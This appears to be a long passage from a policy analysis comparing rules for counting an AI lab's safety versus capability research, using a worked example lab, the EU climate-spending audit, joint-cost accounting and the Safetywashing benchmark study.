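Under proportional allocation, the example lab splits each project's cost between safety and capability using the percentages assumed at the start. It counts 40 of the 200 units in preference training (project B) as safety, along with 50 of the 100 in supervision methods (C), 48 of the 60 in interpretability (D) and all 40 in dangerous-capability tests (E). It counts none of large-scale training (A) as safety. The safety total is 178 units, which gives a safety share of 17.8% and a capability share of 82.2%.

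Someone who asks how much of a lab's research goes to safety probably wants to count safety work wherever it happens, and this rule comes closest to doing that. In both preference training and interpretability, the lab counts only the safety work as safety research. As under the primary-purpose rule, it counts every unit once, so the shares add up to 100%.

The share also changes gradually. If the lab decides that project C is 51% safety instead of 50%, its safety share rises from 17.8% to 17.9%, whereas the primary-purpose figure would double. If the lab halves the safety work inside preference training and uses the time for capability, the share falls to 15.8%, a cut that would not show up under either of the previous two rules. Moving safety staff into or out of a separate team doesn't change the share as long as the lab updates its percentages. A filter that takes up 10 units of large-scale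 training adds one percentage point to the share, whereas it could add 60 points under the significant-objective rule.

To get these advantages, the lab needs a believable percentage for every dual-purpose project.

### Time records, judgment and fixed percentages

Staff time records are one possible source for the split. Universities already keep them, because a researcher's salary often comes from several grants. Imperial College London's *Timesheets Due Report* (2017), a guide for departments, describes a monthly list of staff who work on more than one funder's awards, with the percentage of their time charged to each. Departments use the list to help complete timesheets, which could make the records less reliable, because someone who can see the expected percentages may copy them.

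Time records work best when people do different work for each purpose. A researcher who spends Monday on one grant and Tuesday on another can easily divide the time between them, but one who spends both days building a critic that finds both sabotage and ordinary bugs cannot say which hours were for safety. Staff time can also be a poor guide to compute. Suppose the researchers in project C divide their hours equally between testing for deception and improving answers to programming tasks, but the programming work uses 90% of the compute. The project is then 50% safety by staff time and 10% by compute.

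A lab could instead ask someone who knows the project to estimate a percentage. That person can consider evidence that timesheets leave out, such as why the lab chose a large experiment over a small one, but outsiders will find the estimate hard to check. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US public body, faced this difficulty in the 1930s when it divided the cost of its dams between navigation, flood control and electric power. According to *Cost Allocation* (Young, 1985), the TVA said that it relied on judgment and not on any one formula. In a 1942 study, Ransmeier likened pure judgment to a "trance method", but reported that the TVA had used a formula and then rounded the results. An AI lab that works this way could publish the formula and the adjustments. It could also have two people estimate each percentage separately, and report how much their estimates differed.

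British funders of health research use a simpler method, dividing each award equally among its health categories instead of estimating shares. *Health research*, a page from UKRI, the UK's public research funding agency, explains that individual funders could once report how much they spent on cancer, but they used different definitions, methods and periods. In 2004 they designed the Health Research Classification System to make the figures consistent. The Medical Research Council's *Methodology for MRC portfolio analysis* describes the system's 21 categories of health and disease and 48 types of research activity, from basic to applied. An award can have up to five health categories. If it has four, each receives 25%, however much of the work concerns it, according to *A 10-year impact assessment of the Efficacy and Mechanism Evaluation (EME) programme*. Funders chose the health categories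 by hand until 2018, when they were replaced in this task by software that reads public titles and abstracts.

An equal split is easy to apply and the totals add up, but it overstates minor aims. The example lab would count half of preference training as safety, although it believes the true figure is 20%. If it added a token safety aim to large-scale training, it would count another 300 units as safety, raising its safety share by 30 percentage points.

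A lab could also set a coefficient, a fixed percentage for every project of a certain type. For example, it could count 100% of each project whose only or main aim is safety (D and E) and 40% of any other project with an important safety aim (B and C). The table compares how many units the example lab would count as safety under each method.

| Project | Total units | Estimated percentages | Equal split | Fixed coefficients |
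|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A. Large-scale training | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B. Preference training | 200 | 40 | 100 | 80 |
| C. Supervision methods | 100 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| D. Interpretability | 60 | 48 | 30 | 60 |
| E. Dangerous-capability tests | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| **Safety share** | | **17.8%** | **22%** | **22%** |

The equal split and the coefficients both put the lab's safety share at 22%, but this is a coincidence, since they assign different safety shares to three of the five projects. Under both methods, the excess over 17.8% comes mainly from preference training. That project is so large that changing its safety share by five percentage points changes the lab's by one point.

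A lab can reduce the number of difficult cases by breaking projects into parts before estimating anything. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Attributing the costs of health and social care research (AcoRD)*, the guidance on who pays for clinical studies in Britain, breaks a study into activities and assigns each to one of three types of cost, mainly by its primary purpose. An AI lab could likewise separate collecting refusal examples from the rest of preference training and count that work wholly as safety. It would then need a percentage only for work it could not separate, such as the training run that uses all the examples together.

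### The EU's climate coefficients

The European Union has used coefficients on a much larger scale. It committed to spending at least 20% of its 2014–2020 budget on climate action. To measure this, the European Commission, the EU's executive, counted 100% of spending that it expected to make a significant contribution, 40% of spending with a moderate expected contribution, and none of the spending with little or no expected contribution. It adapted this method from the Rio markers for development aid. In 2021 the Commission reported that the EU had met the target, with €216 billion of climate spending, or 20.1% of the budget.

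*Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022), a review by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, concluded that the Commission had overstated climate spending by at least €72 billion. The auditors reapplied the same three coefficients, using scientific studies and their own earlier inspections, and found that a more reasonable figure was about €144 billion, or 13% of the budget.

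More than 80% of the overstatement was in farm spending. One of the largest items was €17.5 billion of ordinary payments to farmers. The Commission counted some of this money because farmers could lose part of it if they broke certain environmental rules. It used 20% as a proxy for the penalty and applied the 40% coefficient to that, which came to 8% of the payments. The auditors found that actual penalties were well below 20% and that farmers often received only a warning. They also considered 8% too small to call a moderate contribution, and counted none of the money.

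The Commission had counted another €16.1 billion, at 100%, for payments to farmers in mountains and other difficult areas. These payments do not directly address climate change, and they encourage farmers to keep producing, which keeps emissions up. The Commission had also counted €11.6 billion, using the 40% coefficient, for village services and other local projects in rural areas. The auditors looked at 17 projects from one of these programs and found that ten concerned local roads and only two had any link to climate.

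Some of the errors came from inconsistency. The Commission gave railway projects a coefficient of 100% in the fund for transport and energy links, but 40% in another fund. It also recounted projects in the first fund using coefficients from the next budget period, which raised that fund's climate spending from €11 billion to €21 billion. Without the extra €10 billion, the Commission would have reported roughly 19% and missed its target. Yet when the auditors had earlier asked it to lower the farm coefficients, it agreed only in part, because it wanted to keep the method the same until the period ended.

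The European Court of Auditors called its own figures indicative, and they do not settle how much the EU spent on climate action. Like the Commission, the auditors had to count spending at 0%, 40% or 100%, and they followed the Commission's method even where it gave a doubtful result. For example, they accepted €28 billion for "greening", a scheme for more environmentally friendly farming, because its legal text mentions climate aims, although studies had found that it changed farming practices on only 2–5% of farmland. The true amount could therefore be lower than €144 billion, particularly if measured by results instead of aims. The Commission defended the coefficients because they are easy to apply and need little administration, which is true, and the auditors agreed that a method should not be a heavy burden.

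The farm payments are a warning for AI labs because a small percentage of something very large can add a lot to a total. If the example lab counted 8% of large-scale training as safety, it would add 48 units, more than all of its dangerous-capability tests, and its safety share would rise from 17.8% to 22.6%. The lab could ignore any percentage below, say, 10%, but that would leave out real safety work in its largest projects.

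### A shared cost has no single correct division

Better evidence would have corrected many of the Commission's mistakes, but even perfect records may not determine how to divide a cost that serves two purposes. In a standard example of what accountants call a joint cost, a meat packer buys a steer and sells the beef and the hide. The packer cannot buy one without the other, so no receipt shows how much of the price was for the beef.

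Arthur Thomas, an accounting scholar, concluded that the problem affects much of ordinary accounting. In two studies for the American Accounting Association, he argued that the usual allocations are arbitrary and "incorrigible", meaning that no observation could show one to be right or wrong (Callen 1977, *Financial Cost Allocations*). When several machines together produce a firm's income, for example, there is no fact about how much each machine produced. An AI lab has the same difficulty when one training run makes a model both safer and more useful.

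A simple example shows why a lab could reasonably split a project's cost in more than one way. A project that serves both aims costs 100 units. The lab estimates that a version for capability alone would have cost 80 and a version for safety alone 50. Separate projects would therefore have cost 130, so combining them saves 30.

The lab spends 20 more because it wants safety as well as capability, which is the difference between 100 and 80. Environmental statisticians try to count the same kind of extra cost when a firm buys a cleaner production line. The extra cost is the right figure for someone who wants to know how much the lab would save by dropping its safety aim.

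The stand-alone cost of 50 is what the lab would have to spend to get the same safety work without the capability work. A government considering paying for this research itself would want to know this figure.

Neither figure can be used to divide the project's whole cost of 100 units. The extra costs are 20 for safety and 50 for capability, which total only 70, while the stand-alone costs are 50 and 80, which total 130. To make the parts add up to 100, the lab has to decide how to divide the saving between the two aims.

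The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, is one way to decide. It is the average amount that each aim adds to the cost, taken over every order in which the lab could add the aims. If safety comes first, it adds 50, and capability then adds 50. If capability comes first, it adds 80, and safety then adds 20. With each order given equal weight:

safety = (50 + 20) ÷ 2 = 35

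capability = (80 + 50) ÷ 2 = 65

The resulting 35% for safety is a fair share of the cost if neither aim has a better claim to come first. If the lab would clearly have run the project for capability anyway, a reader may reasonably reject that assumption and prefer the figure of 20.

Young describes two tests of a fair division. No purpose's share should exceed its stand-alone cost, because pursuing it separately would then be cheaper, and no share should be less than the extra cost of adding that purpose, because the others would then be subsidizing it. In this case any figure for safety from 20 to 50 passes both tests. With two aims, the width of that range always equals the amount saved by combining them, so the room for dispute depends on how much the work overlaps. In Callen's example, two investments would cost $1,000 and $500 separately but $1,484 together, which leaves only $16 to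 dispute.

The range is much wider for some safety research. Suppose every part of project C, the supervision methods, is needed for both aims, so the project would still cost 100 units if the lab dropped either one. The extra cost of safety is then zero and its stand-alone cost is 100, so any percentage passes both tests. The Shapley value is 50%, the same as under the British equal split, but only because the calculation treats the two aims alike, not because of anything measured about the project. The lab's overall safety share could be anywhere from 12.8% to 22.8%, depending on the percentage chosen for C.

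Callen used the Shapley value to argue that Thomas was too pessimistic. He listed three conditions for dividing costs between a firm's investments:

- If an investment does not affect the rest of the firm, its allocation should depend only on its own costs and income.
- If two investments do not affect each other, their joint allocation should be the sum of their separate ones.
- Investments with identical costs and income should receive identical allocations.

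Only the Shapley value satisfies all three conditions, so accountants who accept them have only one defensible answer. This is a good reply to the charge that all divisions are equally good. It is a weaker reply to the charge of incorrigibility, because no observation could show that these are the right conditions, and Callen made his conclusion depend on the profession accepting them. Grinyer and Kouhy's later article, *Matching and incorrigibility*, still described the problem as unresolved.

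Other formulas often give similar results. Engineers who plan dams charge each purpose its extra cost and then divide the remainder according to how much each purpose gains from sharing. For the 100-unit project, this also gives 35 for safety. Dividing the cost in proportion to stand-alone costs gives 38.5. For the TVA's dams, whose actual costs Young reproduces, the Shapley value assigns about $194 million of the $413 million total to electric power, and the engineers' method assigns about $196 million. The two fairness tests would have allowed anything from $111 million to $250 million. For an AI lab, the choice between reasonable formulas may therefore matter less than the choice of which question to answer.

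All of these formulas also need cost estimates for projects that nobody carried out. If capability alone would have cost 90 units instead of 80, the extra cost of safety falls from 20 to 10 and its Shapley value falls from 35 to 30. People at the lab are best placed to estimate such costs.

### Does a percentage give false precision?

Critics could fairly object that the example lab's figure of 17.8% looks like a measurement but depends on guesses. If honest estimates could range from 10% to 35% for preference training, 30% to 70% for supervision methods, and 60% to 95% for interpretability, the safety share could be anywhere between 12.6% and 23.7%. Independent errors might partly cancel, but the same company sets all of the percentages and prefers a high result, so the errors could easily be in the same direction. If managers raised each of the three estimates by ten percentage points,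 the share would rise from 17.8% to 21.4%, and nobody could prove that any one estimate was wrong.

Labs may not yet have the records to do much better. Gan describes the labels behind Anthropic's 6% figure as best-effort, and splitting each project by percentage would require more detailed judgments than labeling it.

However, the other rules have the same uncertainty and make it less visible. The example lab's primary-purpose share depends heavily on one judgment about project C, and a reader of the published figure cannot see that the decision was close. Under proportional allocation, the lab must state its estimate for each project. A reader who thinks that only 10% of preference training is for safety can change that one number and recalculate the lab's share as 15.8%.

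A lab can also publish a range. Thomas used the idea of a "range of ambiguity", meaning how much an assigned amount can vary with the choice of method. For the 100-unit project, the range would run from 20 to 50 if the lab considered both the extra cost and the stand-alone cost. For the lab as a whole, publishing "roughly 13% to 24%" would be more honest than publishing 17.8%. The range would still rule out claims that a third of the lab's research is for safety or that almost none is.

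Ranges are less helpful for comparing labs, because they may overlap and the labs may use different methods. Companies have long had this problem when comparing their own divisions. In a chapter of Young's collection, Biddle and Steinberg report that 306 of the 346 firms in a 1968 survey divided shared costs among their divisions, and that over 73% of the firms used more than one method. The researchers who ran the survey studied six of the firms closely and found that changing the method could change which divisions appeared to perform best. Similarly, two AI labs with published shares of 15% and 18% could switch order if both used the same percentages for the same kinds of work.

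Common rules would help with this even if crude. The UK Clinical Research Collaboration's *UK Health Research Analysis 2022* (2023), a national study of research funding, says anyone may use and distribute the British classification but should not alter it. AI labs could agree on a similar document with one coefficient for preference training, another for interpretability, and so on. The coefficients would be wrong for some projects, perhaps by a lot, but a lab could not choose its own to improve its position.

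The labs would also have to set the coefficients before they knew the results and recalculate earlier years after any change, as NIH did.

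## Counting only work with little capability benefit

A regulator who wants to slow the growth of AI capabilities has little reason to care why a lab ran a project, because a project that makes the next model better at programming does so whether the team wanted to catch sabotage or win customers. Under the strict exclusion rule, a lab therefore counts work as safety only if it has little or no capability benefit. In the example lab, large-scale training (project A), preference training (B) and supervision methods (C) clearly don't qualify. Interpretability (D) doesn't qualify either if engineers can use its findings to improve models or make them cheaper to run. If only the dangerous-capability tests (E) qualify, the lab counts 40 of its 1,000 units as safety, or 4%.

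Capability spillover matters most when a lab does little capability research directly. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, direct capability research takes 5% of compute, so the assumed spillover of another 5% doubles the lab's effective capability effort. At a lab that spent 60% of its compute on capability research, the same spillover would increase that effort by only a twelfth.

A strict definition also makes it harder to evade a limit on capability research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly all proposals to slow AI development depend on labs reporting how they use their compute, because a lab could otherwise do prohibited work on chips that nobody monitors. Under a loose definition of safety, a lab could report capability research openly as safety research. Under the strict exclusion rule, adding a safety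 aim to a project's documents doesn't help the lab, because the project's capability benefit stays the same.

People with no interest in regulation may want the figure too. Someone who thinks AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable might ask how much of a lab's work protects people without also speeding up development. For the example lab, 4% is a reasonable answer.

### Where Dean and Larsen draw the line

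Dean and Larsen, in their proposal for shifting compute away from capability research, define capability compute as compute with "any positive capabilities effects", including compute for work that also improves safety. Their main examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running AI systems inside the company to support any of these. Most preference training would count as capability under this definition, whatever the lab's reasons.

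They illustrate the idea with an example of what a lab might publish:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---:|
| Capability R&D | 64% |
| R&D with minimal capability benefits | 4% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the lab also trains on the results | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

These percentages illustrate the format and do not come from any lab's records. The 4% for R&D with minimal capability benefits is about 6% of all R&D compute, the same as Anthropic's figure for July. The match is not evidence about Anthropic, which seems to have used a different rule.

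Dean and Larsen also show how the disclosure might look after the lab moves compute away from capability R&D. Capability R&D falls to 19% of all compute, R&D with minimal capability benefits rises to 11%, and serving customers rises to 51%. The strict share of R&D compute would then be about 37%, more than six times as high as before, although the amount of qualifying work would have less than tripled. They roughly estimate that shifting compute this way from January 2027, with a 15% cap, would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a period of extremely fast progress in which AI systems improve AI) by a year. The delay would be shorter if labs could meet the cap by relabeling dual-purpose work.

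Dean and Larsen acknowledge that a crisp definition is difficult and that there are many edge cases. Their wording varies. They describe capability compute as having "any" positive effect on capability, but allow R&D with "minimal" capability benefits to fall outside that category. For AI systems that the lab runs internally, they ask whether the benefits are "significant".

The example lab's safety share depends on how it words the limit on capability benefit. If any benefit disqualifies a project, even the dangerous-capability tests could be excluded, since they have a small one. The share would then be 0%. If the lab allows minimal benefits, the share is 4%. If it allows anything short of a significant benefit, interpretability might also qualify, which would make the share 10%.

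Dean and Larsen consider the exact definition unimportant as long as labs cannot use exempt compute for work with large capability benefits. That is reasonable for a limit on capability research, because exempting both interpretability and dangerous-capability tests would reduce the example lab's capability total only from 1,000 units to 900. The definition matters more for measuring the safety share, which the same exemption would raise from zero to 10%.

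The exempt category can also include work that has nothing to do with safety. For example, a study of which industries use a chatbot may neither improve the model nor make it safer. If a lab publishes only its totals for capability and non-capability R&D, the non-capability figure is an upper limit on its strict safety share.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

One reason to be strict is that apparent progress on safety can simply be progress on capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow general capability. They used principal component analysis to combine the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score per model. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results. They also separately analyzed 27 base models, which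 had completed only their main training run, and generally found similar patterns.

They then ranked the chat models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They treated correlations below 40% as low, while the average correlation between the capability benchmarks was 67.5%. The table shows selected results, with higher scores always meaning safer behavior.

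| Benchmark | What a model needs to do well | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---:|
| ETHICS | Recognize everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid repeating common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Give the kind of answers people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Answer expert science questions, often in oversight experiments | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treat different groups of people equally | 33% |
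| Human Jailbreaks | Resist prompts designed to get around its safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Avoid repeating the answer a user wants to hear | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −88% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured general capability and training compute. A lab could improve its scores on these benchmarks by training a larger model, and then present the improvement as progress on safety. The researchers called this "safetywashing", though it need not be deliberate. They thought that people often accept work as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it.

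It was hard to predict which benchmarks would correlate with capability. For example, of two common measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, one had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy in chat models and the other only 20.1%. Ren and colleagues therefore wanted to define safety research as research whose goals are measurably separate from general capability, a definition close to the strict exclusion rule.

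The study is good evidence against using benchmark scores alone to claim progress on safety. It does not show that half of safety research improves capability, because it measured the opposite relationship. More capable models scored higher on TruthfulQA, but a project to reduce false answers would not necessarily make a model better at mathematics. A low correlation also doesn't prove that a project has no capability benefit, since a team working on resistance to jailbreaks might build tools that also speed up ordinary training.

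The study also leaves out interpretability, which had no well-established benchmarks, so its results don't show whether project D should qualify. The models all date from 2024 or earlier and range from very small ones to some of the stronger open models of the time, so the correlations among today's frontier models could be quite different.

A lab can test a safety method more directly by training two copies of the same model, one with the method and one without, and comparing their capabilities. This would show whether the method makes the model more capable, but not whether another team will later find a new use for the method.

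### The dispute over preference training

It can be hard to agree on a project's effects, even years later. Paul Christiano helped develop preference training, known technically as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and worked on it from 2017 to 2020 for safety reasons. After the success of ChatGPT, which used RLHF, some people in the field argued that his work had done more harm than good by speeding up AI development.

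Christiano (2023) defended the decision in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He thought the simplest plausible ways of making AI do what people intend involved people evaluating its actions and training it to choose the ones they rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into difficulties, partly because people find it hard to evaluate an action's consequences. He also said that RLHF research was not automatically good, and that safety researchers should work on real safety problems instead of assuming that any progress on RLHF was progress on safety.

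Christiano argued that the method's capability benefit was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". Imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy examples of good answers, worked nearly as well, and cruder techniques could fix many of the obvious problems.

One critic, commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, was baffled by this claim so soon after ChatGPT's success. The critic said that preference training was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and OpenAI's earlier language model GPT-3, and probably deserved most of the credit. The critic's best guess was that ChatGPT had done as much for capability research as an extra investment of about $10 billion, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation.

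A commenter on the same post questioned whether Christiano's work had made much difference to ChatGPT. John Schulman's team at OpenAI built ChatGPT, and Schulman already specialized in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. He had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, and the commenter thought he would probably have used preference training or something equally good anyway.

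The critic is more persuasive than the reply on whether the method was useful, but less persuasive on how much credit or blame the original research deserves. If other researchers would have developed the method a year later, the original project only brought the gains forward by a year. The $10 billion figure is a guess, and it includes the effects of competition between companies as well as technical improvement. If a lab counted competitive effects as capability benefits, it would have to exclude any safety feature that made its products more popular.

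A lab applying Dean and Larsen's definition would ask whether its own preference training improves its models, and count the compute as capability if so. It would not need to settle what other researchers would have done. A rule that excludes work with "any" capability benefit would exclude this training even if the benefit was small, as Christiano claimed, but a rule that allows "minimal" benefit might have counted it as safety.

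### Aims are known early, effects late

Christiano began working on preference training in 2017, and people were still arguing about its effects in 2023. A lab publishing its safety share in 2018 would have had to predict those effects. The strict exclusion rule therefore often depends on forecasts, and a lab that wants a high figure can make optimistic forecasts just as it can describe its aims optimistically. A manager would struggle to argue that preference training has no capability benefit, but could more easily say that interpretability is years away from helping a product.

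This is the main argument for classifying research by its aim instead. A comment on *Defining alignment research*, a post about the boundary between safety and capability, defines alignment research as research whose goals are "primarily about how to make AIs aligned", where aligned AIs are those that act as people intend. But under this definition, a project would still count as alignment research if it turned out to speed up capability a great deal, and a regulator trying to slow development would want to know about that effect.

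Defenders of the strict rule can answer that a rough forecast is better than ignoring effects. Even an approximate estimate of the spillover would help a regulator choose compute shares, because the results of Gan's model depend heavily on it. Evidence also improves before the final effects are known. The AI Futures Project suggests, as one option, that auditors estimate how much a company would gain by using insights from its safety research in its frontier models. They could do this soon after a project produced results, though they would miss uses that nobody had thought of.

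The lab could also revise old figures. Suppose the example lab initially judges that interpretability has little capability benefit and reports a safety share of 10%. Two years later, engineers use the findings to make the lab's models much cheaper to run. The lab could then lower the earlier figure to 4% and explain why. This would make the record more accurate but would not help a regulator who had already relied on the 10% figure to make a decision.

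### Does the rule favor useless research?

The rule could also reward safety research for being impractical. Suppose two teams look for ways to stop models from inventing facts. One finds a method that works on the lab's best model, and the product team adopts it because it makes answers more accurate. The other finds a method that works only on a small experimental model. Under the strict exclusion rule, the lab may be able to count only the second project as safety research.

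Safety researchers have good reasons to work closely with the people who build frontier models. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a personal web page about work that combines the two, points out that changes to models can create new safety problems. For example, a model that accepts longer texts and uploaded documents may be open to new kinds of attack. Researchers who understand the latest models can respond to such changes more quickly, and their work is more likely to end up in the models people use. A lab could lose these advantages if it kept its safety researchers away from product development to protect its strict share.

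However, a safety method can be useful in a product without making the model more capable. A filter that blocks instructions for building weapons protects people but does not make the model better at programming. The same may be true of training a model to resist jailbreaks. A lab could therefore do a lot of practical safety work and still have a high strict share, if it considers only direct benefits to capability. If it also considered indirect benefits, such as when a filter lets it release a model sooner and earn more money for research, hardly any work would qualify.

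Defenders can also say that labs have commercial reasons to fund research that improves their products, so outsiders should pay more attention to research that doesn't. This is only partly convincing, because commercial value can vary within a project. In project C, finding ordinary bugs has obvious commercial value, but finding rare cases of deliberate sabotage may have much less. A lab could keep the first part and neglect the second without changing the strict share, which excludes the whole project.

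The example lab could cancel both supervision methods and interpretability, move all 160 units to large-scale training, and still report a safety share of 4%. A cap on capability compute could even encourage this, because Projects A to D would all count toward the same cap, and a lab under commercial pressure might well cut C and D before its main training runs. A regulator could give dual-purpose safety projects a separate allowance, but would then have to decide which projects qualified, and labs would again have a reason to exaggerate their safety aims.

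How much capability spillover matters depends on the regulator's goal. IFP, a US think tank, says that a deliberately "paced" form of automated AI research might still improve capabilities much faster than today. A regulator that wants paced progress could accept some spillover in exchange for better supervision methods, but one trying to stop capability growth altogether would have more reason to exclude projects that produce it.

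## How far the rule changes the reported figure

The example lab does the same work in every row of this table, but it can report a safety share of 4%, 40% or several figures in between, depending on the counting rule.

| Counting rule | What the lab counts as safety | Units | Safety share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Strict exclusion | E | 40 | 4% |
| Primary purpose, ties to capability | D and E | 100 | 10% |
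| Proportional allocation | 20% of B, 50% of C, 80% of D, all of E | 178 | 17.8% |
| Primary purpose, ties to safety | C, D and E | 200 | 20% |
| Fixed coefficients | 40% of B and C, all of D and E | 220 | 22% |
| Significant objective | B, C, D and E | 400 | 40% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is 36 percentage points, the share of effort in the three dual-purpose projects (B, C and D). The gap equals that share at any lab where all the dual-purpose projects have an important safety aim and a real capability benefit. A lab with hardly any such projects would report nearly the same figure under every rule. If the AI Futures Project is right that most research will be a mixture of safety and capability work, the gap at a real lab could be more than 50 points.

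Only part of the order in the table holds for every lab. A project whose main aim is safety also has safety as a significant objective, so the primary-purpose share can never be higher than the significant-objective share. If the lab counts ties as capability, the coefficient figure always falls between those two. But proportional allocation can give a higher or lower figure than the primary-purpose rule. It gives a higher one here because the lab's biggest dual-purpose project is mainly for capability. At the lab described earlier, with 940 units of pure capability work and 60 of interpretability, proportional allocation gives 4.8%, while the primary-purpose rule gives 6%.

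The choice of rule also affects any calculation that uses a published share. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* defines safety compute as compute that a lab uses neither to serve customers nor to advance the frontier, which is close to strict exclusion. If the example lab's units were compute, an analyst who put its 40% into that paper's model would overstate safety compute by a factor of ten.

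### Adding a safety aim to the largest project

Suppose the lab now states that 5% of large-scale training (project A) is for safety, because the team filters dangerous material out of the training text. That is 30 of the project's 600 units.

- Under proportional allocation, the lab adds 30 units, and its share rises from 17.8% to 20.8%.
- With fixed coefficients, it adds 40% of the project, or 240 units, and its share rises from 22% to 46%.
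- Under the significant-objective rule, it adds all 600 units, and its share rises from 40% to 100%.

The primary-purpose share stays at 10% because project A's main aim is still capability, and the strict share stays at 4% because the project still makes models more capable.

The size of these jumps depends on the size of project A, which is invented. If project A were 30% of the lab's effort, the significant-objective share would rise by 30 points instead of 60. The credit a lab gets for each unit of safety work it claims does not depend on the project's size. Under proportional allocation, the lab gets one unit of credit. The significant-objective rule counts the whole project, so the lab gets 20 units if safety is 5% of the work and two if safety is half. With a 40% coefficient, the lab overcounts when less than 40% of the project is for safety and undercounts when more is.

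The primary-purpose share doesn't move, but it can still be inaccurate, because it leaves out the filtering even if the filtering is real. If the filtering isn't real, the lab has raised its proportional share by three points with a false claim. Proportional allocation doesn't prevent such claims, but it limits what the lab can gain from a small one. To reach 40% under that rule, the lab would have to claim that 37% of its largest training project was for safety, which few people would believe.

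The jump to 100% also assumes that the lab accepts 5% as a significant aim. If the minimum were 10%, the significant-objective share would stay at 40% and the coefficient figure at 22%. The manager of project A would then have a reason to claim 10%. Experience with climate aid suggests that a written threshold would not stop all such claims.

### Merging and splitting projects

A lab can also change its share by redrawing the boundaries between projects. Suppose the interpretability researchers (D) join the preference-training team (B), and the lab records the combined work as one project whose main aim is capability. The new project has 260 units, of which 88 (34%) are for safety. Under the primary-purpose rule the lab now counts only the dangerous-capability tests, so its share falls from 10% to 4%. Its proportional share stays at 17.8%, because the 88 units are the same 40 from B and 48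 from D that it counted before.

Now suppose the lab leaves B and D unchanged but splits the supervision methods (C) into a 50-unit project on catching sabotage and a 50-unit project on improving answers to programming tasks. Each project has a single aim, so there is no longer a tie to break. Under the primary-purpose rule, the lab counts 60 + 40 + 50 = 150 units, or 15%. Under the significant-objective rule, it can no longer count the programming project, so it counts 200 + 50 + 60 + 40 = 350 units, or 35%.

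| Counting rule | Original projects | B and D merged | C split |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict exclusion | 4% | 4% | 4% or 9% |
| Primary purpose, ties to capability | 10% | 4% | 15% |
| Proportional allocation | 17.8% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Primary purpose, ties to safety | 20% | 14% | 15% |
| Fixed coefficients | 22% | 18.4% | 23% |
| Significant objective | 40% | 40% | 35% |

The strict share after the split depends on whether the sabotage project does much to improve capabilities. If its methods also find ordinary bugs, the lab still can't count it as safety research.

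Merging projects can also raise the primary-purpose share. If the lab combined C and D, the new project would have 160 units, 98 of them (61%) for safety. Safety would be its main aim, so the lab would report 20% instead of 10%. A manager could easily defend this merger, since both teams study how to tell whether a model is doing what it appears to be doing.

The exact changes depend on the invented numbers, but the reason for them is general. When a lab counts a mixed project as all safety or all capability, it ignores the other part, and how much it ignores depends on where it draws project boundaries. If the lab recorded all its work as one project, with capability as the main aim and safety as an important second aim, its safety share would be 0% by primary purpose and 100% by significant objective. If it divided the work into single-aim projects, both rules would give 17.8%, though some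 work, including much of preference training, can't be divided this way. Proportional allocation gives 17.8% in either case, provided the lab's estimates don't change with the boundaries.

Smaller units can therefore make an all-or-nothing rule less erratic. *safety blogs*, an outside analysis of what AI labs publish, applies such a rule to publications. A language model estimates the probability that each title is about safety, and the analysis rounds that probability to yes or no. One borderline title among hundreds makes little difference, whereas project C alone makes up a tenth of the example lab. A lab would get a similar benefit from sorting individual computing jobs instead of whole projects, unless it resolved most of the doubtful cases in the same direction.

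A reader who sees only the published share could mistake a reorganization for a change in effort. After the merger of B and D, a journalist could accurately report that the lab's safety share had fallen from 10% to 4%, although every researcher was still doing the same work. Anthropic expects the numbers in its September post to shift if labs coordinate to slow frontier development. It would then be particularly important to know whether a lab had moved compute between projects or redrawn the boundaries between them. If the example lab recalculated the previous year's share with the new boundaries, it would report 4% for both years.

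### Ranking two labs

Suppose a second lab also has 1,000 units of research effort, 150 in pure safety work and 850 in pure capability work. It has no dual-purpose projects and its safety work has little capability benefit, so its safety share is 15% under every rule.

The second lab is ahead under strict exclusion (15% to 4%) and under the primary-purpose rule with ties counted as capability (15% to 10%). The first lab is ahead under proportional allocation (17.8% to 15%), fixed coefficients (22% to 15%) and the significant-objective rule (40% to 15%). It is also ahead under the primary-purpose rule if ties count as safety (20% to 15%), so changing the tie-break alone reverses the order.

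The first lab could get almost any rank by choosing its rule, without misstating any fact about its projects. If its four competitors had only single-aim projects and safety shares of 5%, 15%, 25% and 35%, it would rank last by reporting 4% and first by reporting 40%. The second lab gains nothing by changing its own rule, but it has a reason to argue that every lab should use strict exclusion.

These ranks depend on the invented numbers. In general, two labs can change places only if changing the rule shifts the difference between their shares by more than the original gap. A lab with a share of 60% under every rule would always rank above the first lab.

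The first lab's lead under proportional allocation also depends on uncertain estimates. If 13% of preference training counted as safety instead of 20%, and 36% of the supervision methods instead of 50%, the lab would have 26 + 36 + 48 + 40 = 150 units of safety work and the two labs would be equal. Both estimates are within the ranges honest managers might give.

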